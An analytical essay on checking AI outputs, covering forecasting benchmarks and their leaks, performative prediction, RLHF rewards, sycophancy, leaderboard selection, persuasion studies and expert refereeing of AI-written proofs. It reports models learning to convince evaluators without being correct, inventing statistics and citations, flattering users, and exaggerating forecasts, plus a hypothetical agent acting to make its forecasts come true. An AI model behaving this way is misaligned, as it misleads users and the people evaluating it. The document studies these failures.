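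The same incentive affects AI systems if developers compete for the top place on a leaderboard. It comes from choosing whichever model ranks first, not from training a model to improve its average Brier score.

Witkowski and colleagues, in work on incentive-compatible forecasting competitions, proposed a way to remove the incentive to exaggerate. For each question, the organisers hold a lottery for one point. A forecaster's chance of winning it rises in proportion to how far their proper score beats the average score of the others. Whoever collects the most points wins the prize. Honest forecasts give each person the best chance in every lottery. However, the lotteries add luck, so the organisers need more questions before the best forecaster is likely to win. The guarantee also depends on the events being independent.

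Organisers sometimes need a good combined forecast more than honest individual ones. According to the survey, further work by Lichtendahl and colleagues found that competition can improve the combined forecast. Competitors put more weight on their private information, so their forecasts have less in common and their errors cancel out more when the forecasts are averaged.

### What is hard to fool

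When a prediction is definite, it is very hard to make a wrong one score as correct. If a forecaster says that a bridge will stand for a year and it collapses in March, no argument can make the prediction correct. But the user had to decide before March whether to cross the bridge, when the only evidence from events was how the forecaster's earlier predictions had turned out.

A track record is easier to fake because it depends on who chose the questions, how many other forecasters or versions were tried, and what the score was compared with. Luck, like a checker's random errors, tends to disappear when the forecaster faces new questions. Strategies such as always stating the base rate produce persistent errors. A forecaster who always gives the base rate of rain can pass a calibration test on every new set of questions as long as that rate holds. Their ignorance shows only when they are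 compared with someone who can tell wet days from dry ones.

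## Predictions scored against events: delay, leakage and influence on the result

Comparing two forecasters fairly takes a lot of resolved questions. Suppose the difference between their Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. After $n$ independent questions, the 95% margin of error on the average difference is about $1.96\times0.2/\sqrt n$. Shrinking that margin to 0.02 takes

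$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.2}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 384$$

questions. Even then, a forecaster who really is better by 0.02 has only about an even chance of showing a statistically significant lead. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 785 questions.

Scoring 384 weather forecasts, at one a day, takes just over a year. To score forecasts about the next ten years, the organisers must write hundreds of questions now and wait ten years for the answers. By then nobody will be using the AI system that made the forecasts, and the people who needed them will have made their decisions without knowing how accurate the forecasts were.

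The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had resolved and could be scored. Subject experts did about as well on them as superforecasters, who are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. If the per-question score differences between the two groups had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% margin of error over 38 questions would be 0.064, and a large gap in skill could have gone unnoticed.

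The figure of 384 also assumes that the questions are independent, but many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. If the differences on any two questions have a correlation of 0.01, the standard error of the average never falls below $0.2\times\sqrt{0.01}=0.02$, however many questions the organisers add. A true gap of 0.02 would then be at most one standard error, too small to detect reliably. Adding questions would help only if they came from other years, with different elections and shocks.

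Correlation between events also helps forecasters who gamble. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and each of 1,000 later events has a 90% chance of happening if the first candidate wins and a 10% chance if the second does. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25. A forecaster who assumes the first candidate will win says 90% every time and scores about 0.09 or 0.73, depending on the election. The gambler has an even chance of scoring much better than the honest forecaster, and adding another 1,000 such events wouldn't change those odds.

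### Faster substitutes

Organisers can shorten the wait by scoring a substitute that is available sooner, but a forecaster may then do well on it without being good at the original task.

Scoring forecasters on short-range questions is the mildest substitute for waiting for long-range questions to resolve. ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, can give a new system a provisional rank about ten days after it submits its forecasts. That rank is good evidence of skill on questions that resolve within days, but much weaker evidence of skill on questions that resolve in 2040, and checking whether the skill carries over would mean waiting until then.

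Another substitute is the current opinion of other forecasters. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Organisers can score a forecast against that price before the event, but a system that looks up the price and repeats it gets a perfect score.

Consistency checks don't require knowing the outcome. For example, the chances of rain and of no rain must add up to 100%, and the chance of rain and wind together cannot exceed the chance of rain. A program can test thousands of such relations in seconds, and a forecaster who fails any of them must have made a mistake. However, a forecaster who treats every event as an independent coin toss, giving 50% to rain, 50% to wind and 25% to both, passes them all.

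A forecast of how a law would affect crime rates can never be scored if the legislature rejects the law. Conditional forecasts like this are often the ones policymakers most want. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

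### Testing on the past

Developers can avoid the wait by *backtesting*, or testing a system on events that have already happened. The system is supposed to use only what people knew on some earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways later information leaks in.

A backtest includes only questions that have already been resolved, and this can reveal the answers. For example, someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system given this question in a 2025 backtest can deduce that she didn't, because "yes" could not yet have been marked correct. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early and could be answered by similar deduction, without forecasting.

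Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a similar problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Even weak classifiers using shortcuts in the questions got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the same collection right.

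Search engines can also leak later information, even when the search is limited by date. A search limited to dates before October 2024 returned a page dated January that mentioned Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which it won that October. A filter can remove such a page, but it can't correct the effect of later events on how the other pages are ranked. When Paleka and colleagues searched for Wuhan with a cutoff of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

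The model may also remember more than its developer's stated cutoff date suggests. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date and place of their November meeting. (It might have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.)

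Paleka and colleagues showed that leaks could have inflated published results, but didn't show that they had inflated any particular one. Leaks are still one reason *AI forecasting in 2026* treats several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters as unproven.

Leaks do more damage when developers use backtests to improve a system. According to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in Hindustan Times, start-ups give their systems snapshots of old data, change the instructions, and rerun the same questions to see what would have worked better. If the snapshots contain a leak, this process will favour the version that uses the leaked information best. Training on the questions adds another leak, since a model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primary.

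### How well do AI systems forecast now?

A live test rules out these leaks by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. *ForecastBench* (2024) used this method and found that the best language models at the time were less accurate than superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark. A test found no significant difference between the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), but this doesn't establish that they are equally accurate. The institute calls the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

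The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Superforecasters made them in 2024, and the institute uses statistical adjustments to compare them with later AI forecasts on other questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with human performance at one fixed time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026.

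Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters could see the market price when they answered. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for running so many tests. The comparison is demanding because the benchmark uses a price ten days newer than the one it showed forecasters. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and each did beat it when tested alone.

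On market questions, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. So nearly all of the models' apparent skill on these questions came from the crowd that set the price.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a separate live test in which it hides the human forecasts from the AI systems. A team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots, and a score below zero means the humans won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported a score of −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives −0.26 for the following season. The last two results are too close to call.

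The spring comparison used 99 questions. With the same spread of results, it would take about 830 questions to show that a gap of 1.25 was not due to chance. At 99 questions a season, that would take more than eight seasons, and both teams would have changed long before then.

An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes tournament results like these as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen wrote it a few weeks before the win.

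One of Preseen's developers also turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A person betting at fair odds without skill has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money that much. Among millions of users, a few bold gamblers could still do it by luck, but Preseen's tournament record makes skill more likely in this case.

Together, the live tests suggest that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. They don't support the same claim about questions that take decades to resolve, or about what would happen under an untried policy.

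### Forecasts that change the result

In a live test, the forecast is made before the event and may influence it. Scoring rules such as the Brier score reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

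Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem a general mathematical form in 2020 and called it *performative prediction*. They distinguished two kinds of good prediction, which can differ. A *performatively stable* prediction is the best one for the outcomes it causes, so nobody who saw those outcomes would want to revise it. A *performatively optimal* prediction has the best score when each possible prediction is scored against the outcomes it would cause.

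Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers who see a high figure withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If the system announces a probability $p$, the actual chance becomes

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

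An announcement is honest if $f(p)=p$, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. The Brier scores below follow from the formula, and lower is better.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The system gets its best score by announcing that a run on the bank is certain. That forecast is dishonest, because the system could foresee a 5.4% chance that the bank would be fine, and announcing it very probably destroys the bank. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same Brier score, though the bank's customers would strongly prefer 10%.

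Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, has cases where exactly one forecast is honest and a dishonest one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it is at an extreme.

The size of the distortion depends on the forecaster's influence. Take a yes-or-no question where raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the event's chance by $\alpha$ points. With the Brier score, the best forecast between 0% and 100% misses the actual chance by

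$$\alpha\,\left|p-\tfrac12\right|.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the honest forecast is 80%, the forecaster does best by saying 90%, which raises the actual chance to 82%. Exaggerating improves the average score from 0.160 to 0.154, where lower is better. The gain is small, but training a system on enough such forecasts could teach it to exaggerate.

For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can be designed so that the forecast with the best expected score is as close to honest as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on the forecaster's influence over the outcome. But the penalty for a given error then has to vary enormously from one probability to another. A human expert might lose millions for a mistake near 67% and a few cents for the same mistake near 50%. When a question has three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

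Developers can also train the system by repeatedly fitting the forecast to the outcomes that the previous forecast produced, without rewarding the system for moving those outcomes. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a stable, honest forecast, but its value depends on the first forecast. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% produces a 47.6% chance of a run, and successive revisions fall to 10%. A first forecast of 70% produces a 71.8% chance, and the revisions rise to 90%.

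A predictor with a good record can still do harm. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it shapes and still have the worst possible average error once its influence on them is counted.

Forecasts can influence events. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research on the Black–Scholes–Merton option-pricing formula, which "made itself true" as traders adopted it. A co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that its forecasts probably already have a small effect on markets, because customers trade on them.

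Keeping a forecast secret until the event prevents it from influencing the result. This is practical in a test, but a forecast meant as advice has to be shared beforehand. Backtests also avoid the problem, since no forecast can change the past, but leaks are hardest to prevent there. Secrecy doesn't help if the forecaster can also act. An AI agent that is rewarded when its forecasts come true, and has access to money or computers, could use them to bring about the event.

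### Who decides what happened?

Someone usually has to judge how the wording of a question applies to what happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) contrasts asking whether 2027 will be "especially hot" with asking whether NASA's temperature data will rank it as the warmest year on record. Only the NASA question has a source that settles it, but that question is about one table rather than the climate, much as a formal statement can differ from the problem it was meant to express.

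People and AI systems make mistakes when they resolve questions. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool decided the outcomes. Suppose the resolver reverses 3% of results at random. An event with a true chance of 1% then gets a "yes" with probability

$$0.01\times0.97+0.99\times0.03\approx 3.9\%.$$

A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore say 3.9%. The score measures how well the forecaster predicts the resolver's decision. This matters most for rare events, where the resolver's errors can outnumber the real cases.

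Mistakes that somebody can arrange are more worrying than random ones. Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money, has had several mistaken or disputed resolutions. In March 2025 it paid out as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, before the two governments had reached one. Polymarket sends disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency, and one large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Anyone who can both bet on a question and vote on its answer has a reason to vote dishonestly.

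Traders can also try to move the price instead of the resolution, which matters when people treat the price as a forecast or score other forecasts against it. Field experiments have given different results. In the 1990s, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them before the races, and the odds barely moved overall. More recently, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi randomly shifted prices in 817 online prediction markets. The effect had faded but was still detectable 60 days later, and busier markets were harder to move.

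These attacks change how accurate forecasters appear without changing what happened. If the organisers have kept the evidence, they can correct a bad resolution and recalculate the scores, but recovering money already paid to the winners may be harder.

### Experiments are checkers too

A scientist who predicts the result of an experiment is in the same position as a weather forecaster, with the measurement as the event.

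Every two years since 1994, the protein-structure contest CASP has released the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently worked out, or are about to, but haven't published. Competitors predict the shapes, and assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory measurements, which arrive within months. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy on most of the proteins.

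In a contest like CASP, predictions are checked only against what the laboratory measured, so a correct shape doesn't tell anyone what the protein does in a living cell. Medical trials have the same limit when they use a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. After a heart attack, people with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, expecting them to save lives. When a trial counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Searching thousands of compounds for the one that most improves a surrogate would make it more likely that the chosen drug fails to improve the outcome itself.

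A dispute from September 2026 shows another limit. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that the company's AI agents had found an unusual enzyme system in DNA data. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 to study further. Human scientists then did the laboratory work. The results were released as a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, and the system's function was still unknown.

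The Indian Express article *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that the enzyme was already known. Claude appears to have discovered the wider system around it, including the array of repeated DNA and an additional protein.

A few days later, a biologist named Mestre at the University of Copenhagen said his team had been studying the system for four years and had shared its unpublished work with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). In Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, he asks whether the model reached the result by its own reasoning or was partly guided by his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description, that Claude had not been trained on users' inputs,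 and that its biologists had no access to such conversations.

Laboratories anywhere can test whether the repeats exist, what the enzyme does and whether it can be programmed. The results will be the same whoever had the idea, so they can't settle whether Claude had it independently. The evidence for that is in training data and conversation records, which outsiders can't inspect. An experiment that confirms the biology will make the whole announcement look more credible, so readers need to judge the two claims separately.

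### Slow but hard to fool?

Checking predictions against events can take months, as in CASP, but ForecastBench can give early results in ten days. The check is hard to fool when the event is definite, the forecaster can neither influence it nor learn the result early, and a neutral source will record it. An eclipse is a good example. Under these conditions, users can rely on the check even if the forecaster is far more capable than they are.

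Evaluators can usually repair a test that fails because of a leak or a bad resolution. Fresh questions will expose a system that relied on leaked answers, though evaluators must wait for new events to resolve them. Influence is harder to detect because the outcome agrees with the forecast. If a newspaper announces that a bank run is certain and the bank then fails, the forecast is recorded as perfect even if the announcement caused the run. To detect the influence, evaluators would need to know what would have happened if the newspaper had put the chance at 10%, which no later event can show.

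## Essays, advice and written arguments judged by people

A person checks an essay on a new tax, a letter about treatment options or a plan for rescuing a company by reading it and deciding whether to believe it. No answer key or proof kernel applies. Readers see the text before events have tested any of its claims, and events will never test some of them.

Readers who know the subject can test the claims, but others have to rely on signs that usually accompany good work, such as fluent prose, a confident tone, plenty of detail and references, and a conclusion they already agreed with. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering.

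Signs of expertise such as fluent use of a field's vocabulary work fairly well between people, because writing that way takes some knowledge of the field. They work less well for language models. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid, quoted in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, describes being tempted to say of AI-written proofs that "no human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake".

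### How approval rewards the wrong thing

People cannot score the millions of outputs a model produces in training, so developers collect a smaller number of human judgements, often choices between two replies, and train a *reward model* to predict them. They then reward the AI system for outputs that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

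Suppose raters prefer a correct reply to a wrong one 60% of the time when both sound equally sure, and a confident reply to a hesitant one 70% of the time when both are equally correct. The usual statistical model of such choices combines the two preferences by multiplying or dividing their odds. The odds that a confident wrong reply beats a hesitant correct one are then

$$\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.6/0.4}\approx 1.56,$$

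so it wins about 61% of the time. These raters do prefer correct answers, but training on their choices would still favour the confident mistake. Confidence is also easier to learn. A model can sound sure about every question, but can be correct only about those it is able to answer.

### Better at convincing, no better at the task

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect on real people. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and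 could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One learned from people's judgments of arguments on the same kind of question, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests when checking a program.

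| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

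Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise means its wrong outputs had become more convincing. After the first run, the evaluators were less accurate than random guessing.

The evaluators kept up their effort after the model's training. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Depending on the run, between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes after the model's training, so a larger panel of similar people would probably have had the same problem.

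On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, but they became more consistent afterwards. The trained model's programs were more tangled and harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of these tests, even though the model had never seen them. The trained model also made fewer of the out-of-range errors that the students looked for first.

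When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, it became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The models are old and had only about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators were badly rushed. Reading 3,700 words takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. People can answer these questions, since groups of three to five produced the answer key without a time limit. But giving raters more time may not be enough to protect a training run. The reward model in the first row learned from people who had no time limit, and that run had the largest rise in false acceptances.

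### Agreeing with the user

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model showed too much *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

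A user's message often reveals what the user believes, so a model can agree with the user instead of finding the right answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments where participants discussed personal conflicts with a model, those who received flattering replies became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies higher and trusted the model more, so training on those ratings would produce more flattery.

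### Winning by popular vote

Chatbot Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes, and developers use the ranking to advertise theirs. Wen and colleagues note that such feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous people who spend about a minute on each judgement.

A developer can select a model for the votes it wins without training on those votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies had tested many private versions of their models on the site and could choose which scores to publish. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The top score partly reflects luck, as does the best of many forecasting records. If the 27 versions were identical and random error gave each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. On the site's scale, a 20-point lead over an equally good model would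 imply winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%.

More votes would reduce that error but not the effect of choosing whichever style voters like best. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place was tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released publicly ranked about 30 places lower. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper's analysis and said any developer could submit several versions. They had already begun publishing rankings adjusted for length and formatting. These adjustments help with features a program can count, but flattery and false confidence are much harder to measure.

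### Persuasion and truth

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

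The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After about eight hours of this coaching, they reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity.

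The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per reply and started answering in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. So most of its advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster.

The AI's success in persuading people is not evidence that the policy it argued for was good, because the researchers had fixed its position before each conversation and it would have argued for that position whether or not it was right. Participants also had little chance of checking several hundred words of claims in every reply. These results don't show that the AI's claims were false, or that people were wrong to change their minds, since learning relevant facts is a good reason to do so.

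An earlier study by Hackenburg and other colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), did examine accuracy, covering 19 models and more than 460,000 factual claims. The training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Readers may therefore have some reason to check an unusually convincing argument more carefully, at least if its producer was selected for persuading people.

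### Advice that events can test

Some advice contains a prediction. If an adviser tells a client to fix the rate on a mortgage because interest rates will rise by June, anyone can check in June whether they did. The client can keep a record of such claims and score them like other forecasts.

One person's result is usually poor evidence about whether advice is good, because a patient who follows a recommendation and recovers might have recovered anyway. A randomised trial can settle whether the advice helps a large group, but detecting a small benefit takes many people. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 55% requires about 1,560 patients in each arm. The developer of a chatbot with millions of users could in principle run such a trial by giving users advice from one of two versions at random and comparing how they were doing a year later. Asking for a thumbs-up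 on the same day is much cheaper, but it rewards an encouraging reply to a bad business plan long before the business fails.

Some advice and arguments concern questions that no later event can settle, such as whether a judge's sentence was just or whether someone should have forgiven a brother. People can still judge the reasoning, check the facts it relies on and look for objections it leaves out. But if thoughtful readers approve of a bad argument, nothing that happens later will reveal the mistake. Many essays also make claims that events can test, but a good record on those is only weak support for the rest.

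### Expert referees and written proofs

Human judgement probably works best on proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Only a specialist can judge a difficult proof, but the author has to justify every step, so a referee can reject it because of a gap without showing that the theorem is false. Someone reading advice can rarely demand a justification for every step.

The First Proof project gives AI systems problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published. The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and according to Harvard FAS, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI had been confident in one of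 its proofs that turned out to be wrong. Five of the seven experts who read a proof from another developer's system rated it correct.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second round, for which the organisers recruited thirty specialist referees, three for each of the ten problems. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, allowing 24 hours, no human help and up to 12 pages per solution. One attempt failed for technical reasons, leaving 39 submissions. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names. Two or three referees read each submission, and editors combined their reports into a verdict.

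| Verdict | Meaning | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Any errors are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | The approach may work but needs substantial repair | 3 |
| Reject | The approach cannot clearly be saved | 19 |

The organisers suggested that referees who were unsure whether a fault was minor or major ask themselves whether they would trust a competent mathematician's correction without seeing it. The top two verdicts counted as passes, and at least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

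Many of the failed proofs gave the routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes calling it standard. One submission attributed its main theorem, from which the answer followed almost at once, to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed this, but to an outsider the precise reference would have looked like a sign of rigour.

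In another submission, the system quoted a result as holding at every point, when it holds only at almost every point. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in the exceptions, and Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have struggled to find the mistake. For a probability problem, the referees constructed a counterexample to a lemma the proof depended on.

In one of the harder cases, a proof relied on a "fact" that does not appear in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true, spent a long time trying to prove it, and debated whether to recommend major revisions or rejection. The editors rejected the submission.

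*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later reused these reports to test AI graders. It dropped one system's submissions, which were full of errors, and kept only the remaining proofs on which the referees agreed. This left 16 of at least 29 proofs, of which 13 were flawed, with 24 distinct errors among them. Some of the disagreements may have been slight, such as between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions".

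The referees found many serious errors, but nobody knows how many they missed. Measuring that would require proofs with known, well-hidden faults. The systems also hadn't been trained to satisfy these referees, so the results are closer to average accuracy than to adversarial soundness. A developer could train a reward model on the referees' reports and reward a system for proofs that the model accepts. Wen and colleagues' evidence suggests that the system might then learn to make a weak step look better without repairing it.

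### What helps an expert

The evidence supports giving human judges more time, but letting them use tools or ask questions does not guarantee that they will judge correctly. In Wen and colleagues' study, students could run the programs they were judging, yet they accepted more wrong ones after the AI was trained. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study changed participants' minds even though they could ask it anything.

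Knowledge of the subject probably matters more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is modest, but these people were not experts. First Proof's referees, by contrast, knew which papers to check and which step should be difficult.

Specialist knowledge would make questions more useful. If one step in a 200-step proof is wrong, a reader who asks for a full justification of 20 random steps has a 10% chance of picking it, whereas a specialist can start with the hardest steps. Training a system against specialists might then shift its mistakes to routine steps, which specialists are less likely to question. First Proof's referees could not question the systems, because each system had to submit a finished solution. A second AI system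 could cross-examine the first, but a person would then have to judge the exchange.

Scoring can also discourage bluffing. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), First Proof's third round, released in October 2026, made the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. One way to do that is to deduct marks for wrong proofs. If a correct proof scored 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, submitting a proof with probability $p$ of being correct would have an expected score of $2p-1$, so a system should submit a proof only if it was more likely right than wrong.

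Expert time is the main constraint. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers in the second round cost $117 to produce, and two or three specialists then had to read each one. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, people have to repeat that work for every new system, and their verdicts remain partly subjective.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model that produced its Navier–Stokes result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports that many run to more than 100 pages, and that only 127 of the 372 claimed solutions came with machine-checkable proofs. If each of the other 245 had a single 100-page paper, referees would have 24,500 pages to read, more than 50 times the most that First Proof's thirty referees could have received. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts,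 all without machine-checkable proofs. More may need to be withdrawn, since few people can have read the rest by then.

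## Essays and advice judged by AI models

Developers mostly use another model to judge essays and advice because people are too slow. A training run can collect millions of verdicts from that model, so the system being trained gets far more practice at satisfying one judge than any human writer does.

### Three kinds of AI judge

The reward models used in RLHF are usually language models altered to output a single number instead of text. If replies A and B get the numbers $r_A$ and $r_B$, the estimated chance that a person would prefer A is

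$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

A lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 means 95%. The number has no other meaning.

A *prompted judge* is an ordinary chat model that receives written instructions, a question and one or two replies. It returns a score, often out of ten, or picks the better reply. Developers can change its criteria by rewriting the instructions.

The third kind of judge works from a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that particular question, such as "tells the patient to stop taking ibuprofen". The judge decides whether the reply meets each one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula for the score:

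$$\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

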